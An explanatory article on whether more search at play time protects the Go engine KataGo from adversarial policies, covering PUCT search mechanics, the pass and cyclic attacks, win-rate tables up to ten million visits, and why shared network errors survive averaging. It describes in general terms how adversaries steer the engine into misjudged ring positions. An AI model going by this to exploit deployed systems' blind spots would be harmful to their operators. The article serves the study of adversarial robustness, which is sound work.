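# Whether more search at play time protects Go engines from adversarial exploits

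## How does a Go engine search, and what does an exploit look like?

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays Go, the East Asian board game of territory. David Wu released it in February 2019 with computing resources from his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, and volunteers have since continued its training on their own machines. It plays better than any human, and strong professionals study with it. Like most leading Go programs since DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, it combines a neural network that quickly evaluates a position with a search that uses the network to evaluate many possible continuations before the engine chooses a move.

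In 2022, researchers trained programs that play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs but still beat KataGo in nearly every game, by steering it into positions that its network misjudges. One obvious remedy is to let the engine search more, since search is meant to correct the network's quick judgements and anyone who runs KataGo can increase it with more time or hardware. Whether this works bears on the wider subject of inference-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering or playing rather than during training. Go is a good place to study it because experimenters can set the amount of search and the result of a game is objective.

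### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A single stone in open space has four liberties. A group of forty stones may have twenty liberties or only one, so a large group is not necessarily safe from capture.

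An eye is an empty point, or a small empty region, that a group completely encloses. If a group has one single-point eye, the opponent can fill all the outside liberties and then play into the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. A group with two such eyes is permanently safe, because a stone played in either eye would have no liberties and the other eye would still be open. Players call such a group alive. They call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, and humans usually don't play out the capture. Sometimes two opposing groups, neither with two eyes, enclose each other. The players then race to fill each other's liberties, and a player can lose the race by miscounting.

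A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, players get one point for each intersection their stones occupy or surround. White also gets komi, typically 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Computer Go often uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no such agreement. Every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty region belongs to a player only if it touches no stone of the other colour. A player can therefore lose the points for a large territory by passing before capturing a few dead enemy stones inside it.

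### What the network computes

KataGo's network takes in the position, the recent moves and the rules in use. Two of its several outputs guide the search. The policy prior assigns each legal move, including passing, a probability that expresses, before any search, how likely the move is to be good. The value estimate predicts who will win from the position.

KataGo's network learns its policy and value outputs from games that KataGo plays against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes training that starts from random play and uses no human games. The value output learns to predict the eventual winner, and the policy output learns to predict how the search divided its effort among the candidate moves. The policy prior is thus a compressed imitation of earlier searches, and it guides the searches that produce the next round of training data. Wu also trained the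 network to predict the final score and the owner of each intersection. Ownership targets tie errors to the regions that the network misjudged, which are hard to identify from a win or loss alone.

Wu's first full run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The network that was later attacked had far more training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it took at least 15,881 days of computation on a single V100, a data-centre processor, and about 57 million games. Self-play on that scale should remove any weakness that is easy to stumble on, because the program would have met it and learned from the losses. It gives much less assurance about positions that rarely arise when KataGo plays itself. A blind spot is a family of positions that the network misjudges in the same way.

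### One visit, step by step

KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and favours moves that look promising. The current position is the root of the tree, and each legal move leads to a child position. Each pass of the search through a position is a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how much the engine searches. Wu calls a pass from the root a "playout".

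A visit begins with selection. From the root the search picks a child, then a child of that child, and continues until it steps to a position that is not yet in the tree. At every position $n$ on the way it takes the child $c$ with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT:

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average of the value estimates for $c$ and all positions searched below it so far. $P(c)$ is the policy prior of the move that leads to $c$. $N(c)$ is the number of visits to $c$ so far, and the sum under the root sign adds up the visits to all children $c'$ of $n$. The constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$, which Wu set to 1.1, controls the weight of the second term relative to the first. When it is the opponent's turn in the imagined line, the search looks for the reply that is worst for the engine.

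The first term draws visits to moves that have done well so far. The second draws them to moves that the network favours and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. A move without any visits has no average yet, so KataGo fills the gap with the average of the parent position minus a penalty, $0.2\sqrt{P_{\mathrm{explored}}}$, where $P_{\mathrm{explored}}$ is the total prior of the moves already tried. (In training games KataGo drops this penalty at the root and adds random noise to the priors there, so that unexpected moves get a chance.)

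To illustrate this balance with invented numbers, suppose the root has 100 visits and an average value of 0.18, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table omits the other legal moves, each of which has a small prior.

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Value term $V$ | Exploration term | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.081 | 0.281 |
| B | 0.30 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.274 |
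| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.183 | 0.283 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.004 |

The next visit narrowly goes to C, although A looks better and has forty times as many visits. If C's average does not improve, its exploration term falls to about 0.14 and the search returns to A. D will not be visited for a long time unless the other moves turn out badly. Wu notes that under this rule, if every move had the same value, the visits would end up roughly in proportion to the priors. The search therefore departs from the network's initial preferences only to the extent that the moves' values differ.

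The search then adds the new position to the tree and evaluates it by running the network once, which gives a value estimate for the position and priors for the moves from it. If the new position ends the game, the search uses the actual result instead of an estimate. Older Monte Carlo programs played random moves to the end of the game at this point, and the search is still called Monte Carlo even though it no longer does this.

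The search then updates every position on the path from the new one back to the root, including the new estimate in each position's average and adding one to its visit count. The next visit starts again at the root with slightly different scores, so it may follow a different path.

When the budget runs out, the engine chooses among the root's children with probability proportional to $N(c)^{1/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the engine nearly always plays the most visited move, which may not have the highest average value.

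A search of 1,000 visits averages roughly 1,000 outputs of the same network, at positions that the network itself largely selected. The rules of Go determine a position's value only where a line of play reaches the end of the game. Search works extremely well for ordinary positions because the network's errors differ from position to position and tend to cancel out, and because a tactical point that is hard to judge in advance is often easy to judge a few moves later.

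### How strong "superhuman" is

KataGo is strong even without search. Wang and colleagues estimated their target network's strength on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Playing straight from its policy prior, the network rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits per move it reached about 3,060, enough to place it in the world's top 500. Beyond 128 visits it was stronger than any human, and at 512 it rated about 4,500, when the best human had 3,845. In games between KataGo networks, strength rises roughly with the logarithm of the visit count, so each doubling of the search adds a similar number of Elo points.

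These figures come from a long chain of comparisons that starts with another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, and used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's rating from there. Each comparison assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. That is reasonable for ordinary opponents, but a direct test against a human would still be useful.

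One took place in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean professional ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul and won the match 2–1. Shin had a two-stone handicap, so two black stones were on the board before KataGo's first move. The time limits also favoured him. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, Shin had five hours for the deciding game and a 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that the engine had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. According to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), it ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which are consumer hardware from 2020. The press coverage gives no visit count, so the match can't be placed exactly on the scale above.

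A two-stone handicap is a large advantage between players of this class. Published estimates put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the second and third games, with a 99% chance of winning. Shin had the same winning chance in the first game but began to lose ground after move 70, had a lost position by move 102, and resigned at move 245.

In the second game Shin changed approach, opening with a standard sequence in one corner that ran to move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room for complications. Around move 160 Shin cut off white stones in the centre. This raised Shin's lead from 6 points to 8, but the estimated winning chance fell to as low as 89% because the position had become harder to play. Shin then found the right sequence and won by 4.5 points. In the third game, which had no comparable fight, Shin exchanged territory, built a strong position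 from the top of the board into the centre, recounted the score through the endgame and won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. In *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), the Korean daily 서울신문 attributed the win to a territorial strategy that avoided battles.

Nothing in these accounts looks like an exploit. Shin began with a lead and protected it with sound, cautious play, while KataGo kept reducing it. If the opening estimate of 18.5 points was right, the engine won back 14 of them in the second game and 7 in the third. The result doesn't put humans level with KataGo either. 观察者网 cites the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo as reporting that KataGo had earlier dominated professionals even when it gave them two stones, and before the match few people in the Go world expected Shin to win. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that the best human, on a very good day and with far more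 time, can now keep the gap with KataGo to about two stones. That gap gives "superhuman" a useful meaning here and makes the attacks more surprising.

### The adversary and its two attacks

Wang and colleagues call the engine under attack the victim and the program that plays against it the adversary. During a game, the adversary places stones or passes like any other player, and the victim's network stays fixed. Outside the game, the attacker has the advantage of being able to run the victim's network on any position, though it cannot read the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo can do at least as much. Unlike an engine that is simply stronger, an adversary is built to beat one particular victim. The adversaries in this work beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet human amateurs beat the adversaries, a cycle that Elo ratings cannot represent.

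The pass attack works by getting the victim to pass too early. The adversary claims a small corner and leaves scattered stones in the areas that the victim dominates. A human would consider those stones dead and the victim far ahead. The victim passes, then the adversary passes, and the game ends. Tromp-Taylor rules don't remove dead stones, so the empty areas they share with the victim's stones count for neither player. The adversary's corner counts in full, and the adversary wins.

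KataGo's pass was a mistake by the objective it had trained on, though many Go players would call the loss a technicality. Wang and colleagues considered whether KataGo was simply following the human custom of passing once a game is decided, and rejected that explanation. They had switched off its optional features for human-style endings and set it to rules used often in its training. Those rules were a version of Tromp-Taylor that first removes enemy stones inside provably safe territory, which made the scoring somewhat more favorable to KataGo than the plain rules. The mistake is still a shallow one, because a hard-coded ban on passing while the outcome could still change was enough to make the pass adversary lose all 1,000 games.

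The cyclic attack still works under that ban, and it doesn't depend on scoring conventions, because the victim loses stones on the board. The adversary induces the victim to build a large group in the shape of a ring, with adversary stones both inside and outside it. The ring does not have two eyes, and it has liberties on both its inner and outer sides. The adversary fills these liberties while the victim plays elsewhere, as though the ring were safe. When the adversary fills the last one, it captures the whole ring, and the victim loses more points than it can recover.

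For most of a game that it loses to a cyclic attack, KataGo gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when no defence remains. In Shin's second game, by contrast, the published estimates for the eventual winner never fell below 89%. When a strong opponent makes a position difficult, the estimates change as the difficulty grows.

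A human can also carry out the attack without computer help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it by studying the adversary's games. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the researchers. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, which suggests that the blind spot is not specific to one network. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, whereas Shin, the best player in the world, had needed to receive two. With nine stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

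## How do the adversary's win rates change as KataGo searches more?

KataGo is safe from the pass adversary with 32 visits per move. The cyclic adversary's win rate falls slowly as KataGo searches more, and is still about 72% at ten million visits per move. Wang and colleagues measured both attacks in a paper presented in 2023 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The first version of that paper, from November 2022, contained only the pass attack, so ordinary search settings looked like a sufficient defence.

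### The players

Wang and colleagues mainly attacked a network they call Latest, which was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating when they ran the experiments in 2022. In many games they added the ban on early passing. With the ban, the engine plays almost as well as the original, winning 46% of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits per move.

The adversary's network is much smaller than KataGo's and needs about one forty-eighth of the arithmetic for each evaluation. The adversary searched 600 visits per move in most test games, so KataGo examines about 17,000 times as many positions when it searches ten million visits per move.

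The adversary also searches differently from an ordinary engine, which predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, a reasonable choice when both sides choose moves in similar ways. The adversary uses the victim's network instead. Its standard method draws each reply from the victim's policy prior, as though the victim did not search at all. A more accurate method runs a complete search for the victim at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's visit count, so Wang and colleagues could use it in full only against victims that search little. The adversary therefore usually has a poor model of a victim that searches deeply.

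The two adversaries also trained against different opponents. The pass adversary trained only against victims that did not search. The cyclic adversary began against a weak early KataGo network and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat Latest playing without search, its trainers let the victim search, roughly doubling the visits at each stage from 2 up to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games to reach the next stage.

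### The pass attack fades within a few visits

The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search, using its usual 600 visits. In the tests against KataGo with search, it used 200 visits, which had been enough to win all 160 of its games against KataGo without search.

| KataGo's visits per move | How the adversary predicts KataGo's replies | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
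| 1 (no search) | policy prior only | 100% |
| 8 | policy prior only | 15.3% |
| 8 | full search | 87.8% |
| 16 | full search | 8% |
| 32 or more | either | about 0% |

When KataGo searches with 8 visits, much of the drop in win rate comes from the adversary's poor model of KataGo, since an accurate model restores most of the wins. At 16 visits, the adversary fails even with the accurate model. Giving the adversary more search made no difference against KataGo at 8 visits. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts the limit of the attack at around 8 visits.

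KataGo's network is just as wrong in these games as in the cyclic ones. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games that KataGo played without search, 247 of which it lost by passing. After its last move before the pass, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. Search helps because two consecutive passes end the game, so KataGo can reach the actual result by searching only two moves ahead.

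An example with invented numbers shows how fast this works. Suppose the network values the position after KataGo's pass at 0.99, on a scale from −1 to 1. The next visit through that position tries a pass by the adversary, which ends the game in a loss for KataGo, worth −1. The average for passing drops to about zero. Since passing is the adversary's best reply, later visits tend to return to the same finished game. After five visits, four of them ending there, the average is −0.60, and almost any other move looks better. A total of eight visits may leave few for exploring this reply, especially if the network does not suggest the adversary's pass early on, but sixteen are usually enough.

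Some much cruder attacks stop working well in the same range. Wang and colleagues wrote several by hand, including one that plays random moves around the edge of the board. It won 45% of its games against Latest when Latest played Black without search. None of these scripted attacks worked well once Latest had 4 visits per move.

Since the pass adversary never trained against a searching opponent, its results show only how badly this one attack transfers to opponents that search. Someone could train a pass attack against KataGo with 100 visits, but it would probably fail because the attack needs KataGo to miss that the game can end in two moves.

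### The cyclic attack survives ten million visits

The next table shows the results of the fully trained cyclic adversary, playing at 600 visits per move, against Latest without the passing ban. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the win rate, calculated from the number of wins with the paper's method, Clopper–Pearson. Each interval gives the range of true win rates that are reasonably compatible with the games played.

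| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,048 | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 25 | 51–88% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With the passing ban in place it lost 95.7%, so the ban neither causes nor removes the weakness.

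The bottom row of the table is based on only 25 games, too few to distinguish an adversary that wins half the time from one that wins seven games in eight. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives 76.7% for the same pairing in an appendix, which is well within the interval. The paper also reports that the KataGo with ten million visits ran its search on 1,024 parallel threads, while most of the other tests used one. A search of a given size becomes somewhat weaker as threads are added, because each thread has to choose its next position before the other threads' results are available. A single-threaded search of ten million visits would probably have done a little better.

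The games are rarely close. In the sample the website shows from the ten-million-visit match, the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to build its trap, so it wins by a huge margin if it captures the ring and has almost nothing if the ring escapes. More search changes how often the trap works but has little effect on the score when it does.

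Pelrine, playing the attack by hand, also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move. An earlier attack on a different engine also worked despite search, though the search was smaller. Wang and colleagues report that Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. The attacker won 90% of games when the engine played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

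### Why the two attacks respond so differently

In a cyclic attack, the search has to reach the capture of the ring to expose the mistake, because a pair of passes won't reveal it. The capture may be many moves ahead. At each step before it, KataGo and the adversary both have other moves to consider, and the network keeps rating the positions as won for KataGo. If a few visits do reach the capture, they have little weight against thousands of favourable estimates from nearby positions.

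Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits per move and 25 that it lost with ten million. In each game, they found the last move at which KataGo could still have won and counted the moves from there to the capture of the ring. They assumed that the adversary captured as fast as it could, but included any delaying moves that KataGo actually played. The average was 6.4 moves in the low-search games and 8.4 in the high-search games, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The count was only 3 moves in six of the low-search games and at least 5 in every high-search game.

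The low-search games also used an earlier version of the adversary, trained against victims with up to 256 visits, while the high-search games used the version trained against victims with up to 131,072. This makes the comparison a weaker test of search, but it does show that the attack adapts, as training against a victim that looks further ahead rewards traps that take longer to close.

As the adversary trained, 4,096 visits of search went from a nearly complete defence to almost no defence, although KataGo itself did not change. After 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat Latest without search but won almost no games against 4,096 visits. Its trap at that stage was a large group short of liberties, often not a ring, and KataGo could usually have saved the group until the last move. After about 750 days of computation on a V100 processor, the adversary won 64.6% of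 games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits. It won 94% at 1,206 days and 95.7% at 2,223 days.

If an attacker has to train a new adversary, a defender who searches more forces them to use more computation on training. The full training run took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because each training game against a high-visit victim is slow.

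### Is it really the search that helps?

The adversary's win rate could fall with more search even if KataGo judges the rings no better. The adversary's model of KataGo becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more, and at ten million visits the adversary also faces an opponent very different from those it trained against. Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility that an engine with more search builds fewer rings without understanding them any better.

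Part of the apparent protection from search comes from the adversary's wrong guesses about KataGo's moves, which a better attacker could reduce with moderately more computation. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against one million visits, and in five of those Pelrine found a point where it had a forced win but missed it. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary the same five positions again, this time letting it simulate some of KataGo's search. It found the winning move in all five, needing 10 simulated visits in two of them and 100,000 in the hardest. Had it won all five games, its score would have been 92% instead of 82%.

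The idea that KataGo avoids building rings has less support. The earlier adversary set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in each of ten games it lost to a 1,600-visit KataGo. In four of them, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, but often with a move it might have played anyway to tidy up a won game.

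Wang and colleagues tested KataGo's judgement directly, without the adversary. Pelrine chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, each at the last point where it could still have won, and the team ran longer searches on them. They classed each move as correct, wrong, or inconclusive, meaning that it postponed the decision with a threat the opponent had to answer. They repeated this on the six positions with the short, 3-move gap.

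| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six short traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

More search clearly improves KataGo's judgement of these positions, but it takes a great deal. Even among the short traps, where the ring is only 3 moves from capture, KataGo still misjudged four of the six after searching 100,000 visits. It misjudged the hardest one at 1 million visits and judged it correctly at 2.5 million.

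For a harder test than the weaker adversary's traps, the team took five positions from games that the fully trained adversary had won against KataGo at one million visits, and gave KataGo one billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five. The game records on *Adversarial policies in Go* show that KataGo had originally lost these games by 97.5 to 189.5 points, so the moves it missed were worth a lot of points.

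### How much is a tenfold increase worth?

Win rates are awkward to compare directly, because a fall from 97% to 87% means something different from a fall from 55% to 45%. Log-odds put them on a more even scale. If the adversary wins a fraction $p$ of its games, its log-odds are

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The Elo scale uses the same quantity in other units.

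At 4,096 visits, the adversary's 97.3% gives $\ln(0.973/0.027) = 3.58$. At ten million visits, 72% gives $\ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94$. Between the two, the number of visits grows by a factor of about 2,440, or 3.39 tenfold steps. The slope is therefore

$$\frac{3.58 - 0.94}{3.39} \approx 0.78 \text{ per tenfold increase in visits.}$$

The adversary's odds of winning fall by a factor of about 2.2 each time KataGo searches ten times as much. A straight line through these two points comes close to the other rows of the table. It gives a win rate of 85% at one million visits, where the measured rate was 82%, and 99.8% with no search, where the adversary won every game.

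For comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 Elo points to an earlier KataGo network. That is roughly 490 points per tenfold increase, which multiplies its odds of beating an ordinary opponent by about 17. The estimate comes from games between KataGo networks and may overstate the gain against other opponents, but the difference is large. On the log-odds scale, extra search helps KataGo less than a third as much against the cyclic adversary as it does in normal play.

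The pass attack's odds of winning fell much more sharply. When the adversary modelled KataGo accurately, doubling KataGo's visits from 8 to 16 cut those odds by a factor of about 83, compared with a factor of 1.26 per doubling along the line for the cyclic attack.

If the trend continued past ten million visits per move, the adversary's win rate would fall to 50% at around 160 million visits and to 1% at around $1.3 \times 10^{14}$. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, searching enough to cut the win rate to 1% would take about 1,500 years per move.

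These estimates extrapolate from two points, one of which rests on 25 games, so they should not be taken as forecasts. The line would cross 50% at about 11 million visits if the true win rate at ten million visits were at the low end of its interval, and at about 160 billion if it were at the high end. Over the same interval, the line would cross 1% anywhere from $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ to about $10^{21}$ visits. Just replacing 72% with the appendix's 76.7% triples the 50% estimate, to roughly 490 million visits.

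The line might also bend. Most of the position tests suggest that a trap tends to stop working once KataGo searches enough, so the win rate at a given visit count depends on how many of the adversary's traps still work at that count. The win rate would fall steeply if most traps stopped working at similar visit counts, much as it does for the pass attack, but it would level off if some took far more search to defeat than the rest.

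The billion-visit test hints that the adversary's win rate levels off as KataGo searches more. If the win rate followed the trend line, it would fall from 85% at one million visits to 35% at one billion, so the extra search would save more than half of the games that KataGo loses at one million. It saved none of the five positions tested. If each position had an independent chance of being saved at the rate the line implies, that result would happen about once in 80 tries. However, five positions is a small sample, and the test checked only whether KataGo could find its last chance to escape the trap. With a billion visits on every move, KataGo might have avoided the trap several moves earlier.

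All of this holds the attacker fixed. An adversary trained against ten-million-visit victims, or one with a better model of KataGo's search, would presumably win more often at any given number of visits, as the fully trained adversary did compared with its earlier versions. The slope can also vary with the victim. *Beyond the Board*, from the research institute FAR.AI, reports results for a new cyclic adversary against a December 2023 network that had since trained on cyclic positions. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, a slope of about 1.3.

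The newest published measurements of this kind appear to be in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The latest network in that paper, a similarly retrained one from May 2024, still lost 56% of its games to the adversary at 65,536 visits. No one seems to have published win rates across different visit counts for KataGo networks from 2025 or 2026. The ten-million-visit result comes from a 2022 network that had never trained against the attack, so how a current network would do at that level of search is unknown.

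## Why does looking further ahead not reveal the danger?

In each of the lost games that Wang and colleagues examined move by move, KataGo had a last chance to save its ring and played something else. A search can fail there in two ways. It may never examine the saving move, because the network gives that move a tiny policy prior. Or it may examine both the saving move and the line in which the ring dies, but misjudge the positions where those lines stop. Correcting misjudged positions takes far more search than overcoming a tiny prior, which needs fairly few extra visits. Judging from KataGo's own win estimates, misjudged positions are probably the main cause of these losses.

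### A saving move that the search never tries

Suppose that the favoured move has an average value of 0.90, on the scale from −1 to 1, and that the saving move has a prior of 0.002 and no visits yet. The default value that KataGo gives an unvisited move is about 0.2 below the parent's average once the search has tried nearly all the likely moves, so here it is 0.70. With the constant of 1.1 from Wu, the saving move's PUCT score after $N$ visits is

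$$0.70 + 1.1 \times 0.002 \times \sqrt{N} = 0.70 + 0.0022\sqrt{N}$$

The favoured move has taken nearly all the visits, so its own exploration term is almost zero and its score stays near 0.90. The saving move gets its first visit when the two scores are equal:

$$N \approx \left(\frac{0.90 - 0.70}{0.0022}\right)^2 \approx 8{,}300$$

If the favoured move has a prior of 0.9, its small exploration term raises the number of visits before the search first tries the saving move to about 9,100. A search of 4,096 visits would therefore end without trying it.

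The number of visits before the search first tries a move grows with the inverse square of the move's prior, so halving the prior quadruples the wait. A move with a prior of 0.0005 gets its first visit after about 130,000 visits, and one with a prior of 0.0001 after about 3.3 million. Finding trouble after the favoured move doesn't shorten the wait much, because an unvisited move's default value follows the parent's average and falls when the favoured move's value falls. The unvisited move stays about 0.2 behind for as long as the favoured move holds nearly all the visits.

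A single visit may not be enough either. Wu noticed in informal tests that a good move could get a poor first estimate and then no further visits. If the network's first estimate for the saving move is 0.60, the second visit comes after about 75,000 total visits and the third after about 170,000. For training games, Wu guaranteed a minimum of $\sqrt{2PN}$ visits to every move at the root that the search has tried at least once, where $P$ is the move's prior after KataGo has added its random noise and $N$ is the number of visits in the search. For a prior of 0.002 and a search of 10,000 visits, the minimum is about six.

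### How strongly the prior holds the search back

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, described this pull towards the prior in general terms. They studied the search rule of AlphaZero, which has the same form as KataGo's, and showed that the search divides its visits almost as if it were solving an optimisation problem. The problem is to find the distribution $y$ over moves that maximises

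$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value the search has found for move $a$, $P$ is the policy prior, $c$ is the PUCT constant and $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,y)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$, measures how far $y$ has moved from the prior and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards moves with high values, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior.

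Once $N$ is much larger than the number of legal moves, the penalty's weight is close to $c/\sqrt{N}$. It is about 0.011 at 10,000 visits and 0.0011 at a million, so a hundred times as much search makes it ten times smaller.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a simple way to picture the solution. It is essentially the division of visits at which every move has the same PUCT score, $u$:

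$$y(a) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{P(a)}{u - Q(a)}$$

Under this formula, a small prior matters little once the values are right. Suppose there are only two moves, with priors of 0.998 and 0.002, and the search has correctly found that the unlikely one is better by 0.05. The unlikely move's share reaches one half at about 1,900 visits. If the move were better by 1, its share would reach one half within five visits.

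Real visit counts lag behind this solution because earlier visits to the wrong move stay in the total. If the favoured move has a million visits when the search starts to rate the saving move higher, the saving move needs another million to become the most visited. Grill and colleagues proposed choosing moves from the exact solution instead, since it changes as soon as the values do. Their modified AlphaZero outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks, with the clearest advantage at small search budgets. A Go engine with this change would switch sooner to a saving move that it had valued correctly, but its choice would still depend on the values being correct.

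As the penalty shrinks, the values decide almost everything. If the network rates the losing move at 0.98 and the saving move at 0.96, a search of ten million visits will spend a larger share of them on the losing move than a search of a thousand. The saving move still gets visits, but their number grows only with the square root of the total, roughly as $cP\sqrt{N}/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in value. With a prior of 0.002 and a gap of 0.02, it would receive about 3,500 visits out of a billion.

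In each of five games, KataGo searched a billion visits at its last chance to avoid losing and still chose a losing move, so its search is unlikely to have missed the saving moves. With Wu's constants, a search of that size tries every move at the root with a prior above about six in a million. Unless the network gave the saving moves even smaller priors, the search must have examined them and chosen another move. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have published the priors, and later versions of KataGo may use different constants. Anyone with the game records could check it by running the network on those positions, because it computes a prior for every legal move.

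### Averaging does not remove a shared error

Search usually improves on the network because it combines many estimates. Suppose that all the positions below a certain move have the same true value $v$, and that the network's estimate at position $i$ is

$$x_i = v + s + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is an error peculiar to that position and $s$ is an error common to all of them. If the individual errors are independent, with a typical size of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ estimates is $v + s$ plus a remainder of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and 10,000 visits, the remainder is only 0.003. The common error is as large as it was after one visit. If the ring is doomed, so that $v = -1$, and the network rates every such position at about 0.98, the search returns 0.98 with great precision.

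The cyclic attack probably produces shared errors of this kind because the ring stays on the board in nearly every continuation until one side captures or breaks it. Wang and colleagues tested the ring's effect by comparing pairs of nearly identical boards. They changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group, and shifted the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently. Wu hypothesises that information travels round the ring inside the network, which then counts the same liberties several times.

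The experiment shows that the error depends on the ring. We can fairly safely infer that the error affects most of the positions in a search tree, because a few more stones elsewhere on the board do not break the ring.

Search normally works better when neighbouring positions have similar values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews work from the 1980s on artificial games in which looking further ahead led to worse decisions. The effect was strongest where the true values of nearby positions were only weakly correlated, and later models showed that correlated values could remove it. Nguyen and Ramanujan found that Monte Carlo tree search can also get worse with more search in some artificial games. KataGo has a different problem, since its results against the cyclic attack generally improve with search. Its estimates for neighbouring positions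 are similar, but in the positions this attack creates they share the same error.

Averaging is only part of what the search does. On the opponent's turns it favours replies that are bad for KataGo, so a single true result can attract more visits to the same line. This is how a few visits are enough to expose the pass attack. Against a ring, the search must first reach a position that the network judges correctly, and then return there often enough to outweigh its earlier estimates. If $n$ visits have averaged $v$ and every later visit gives −1, the number of later visits needed to bring the average down to $t$ is

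$$k = n\,\frac{v - t}{1 + t}$$

If a move's first million visits average 0.98, the search must then visit the capture about 165,000 times to lower the average to 0.70, and 980,000 times to lower it to zero. The search can switch sooner if another move already has a higher average, but that move may leave the ring in just as much danger.

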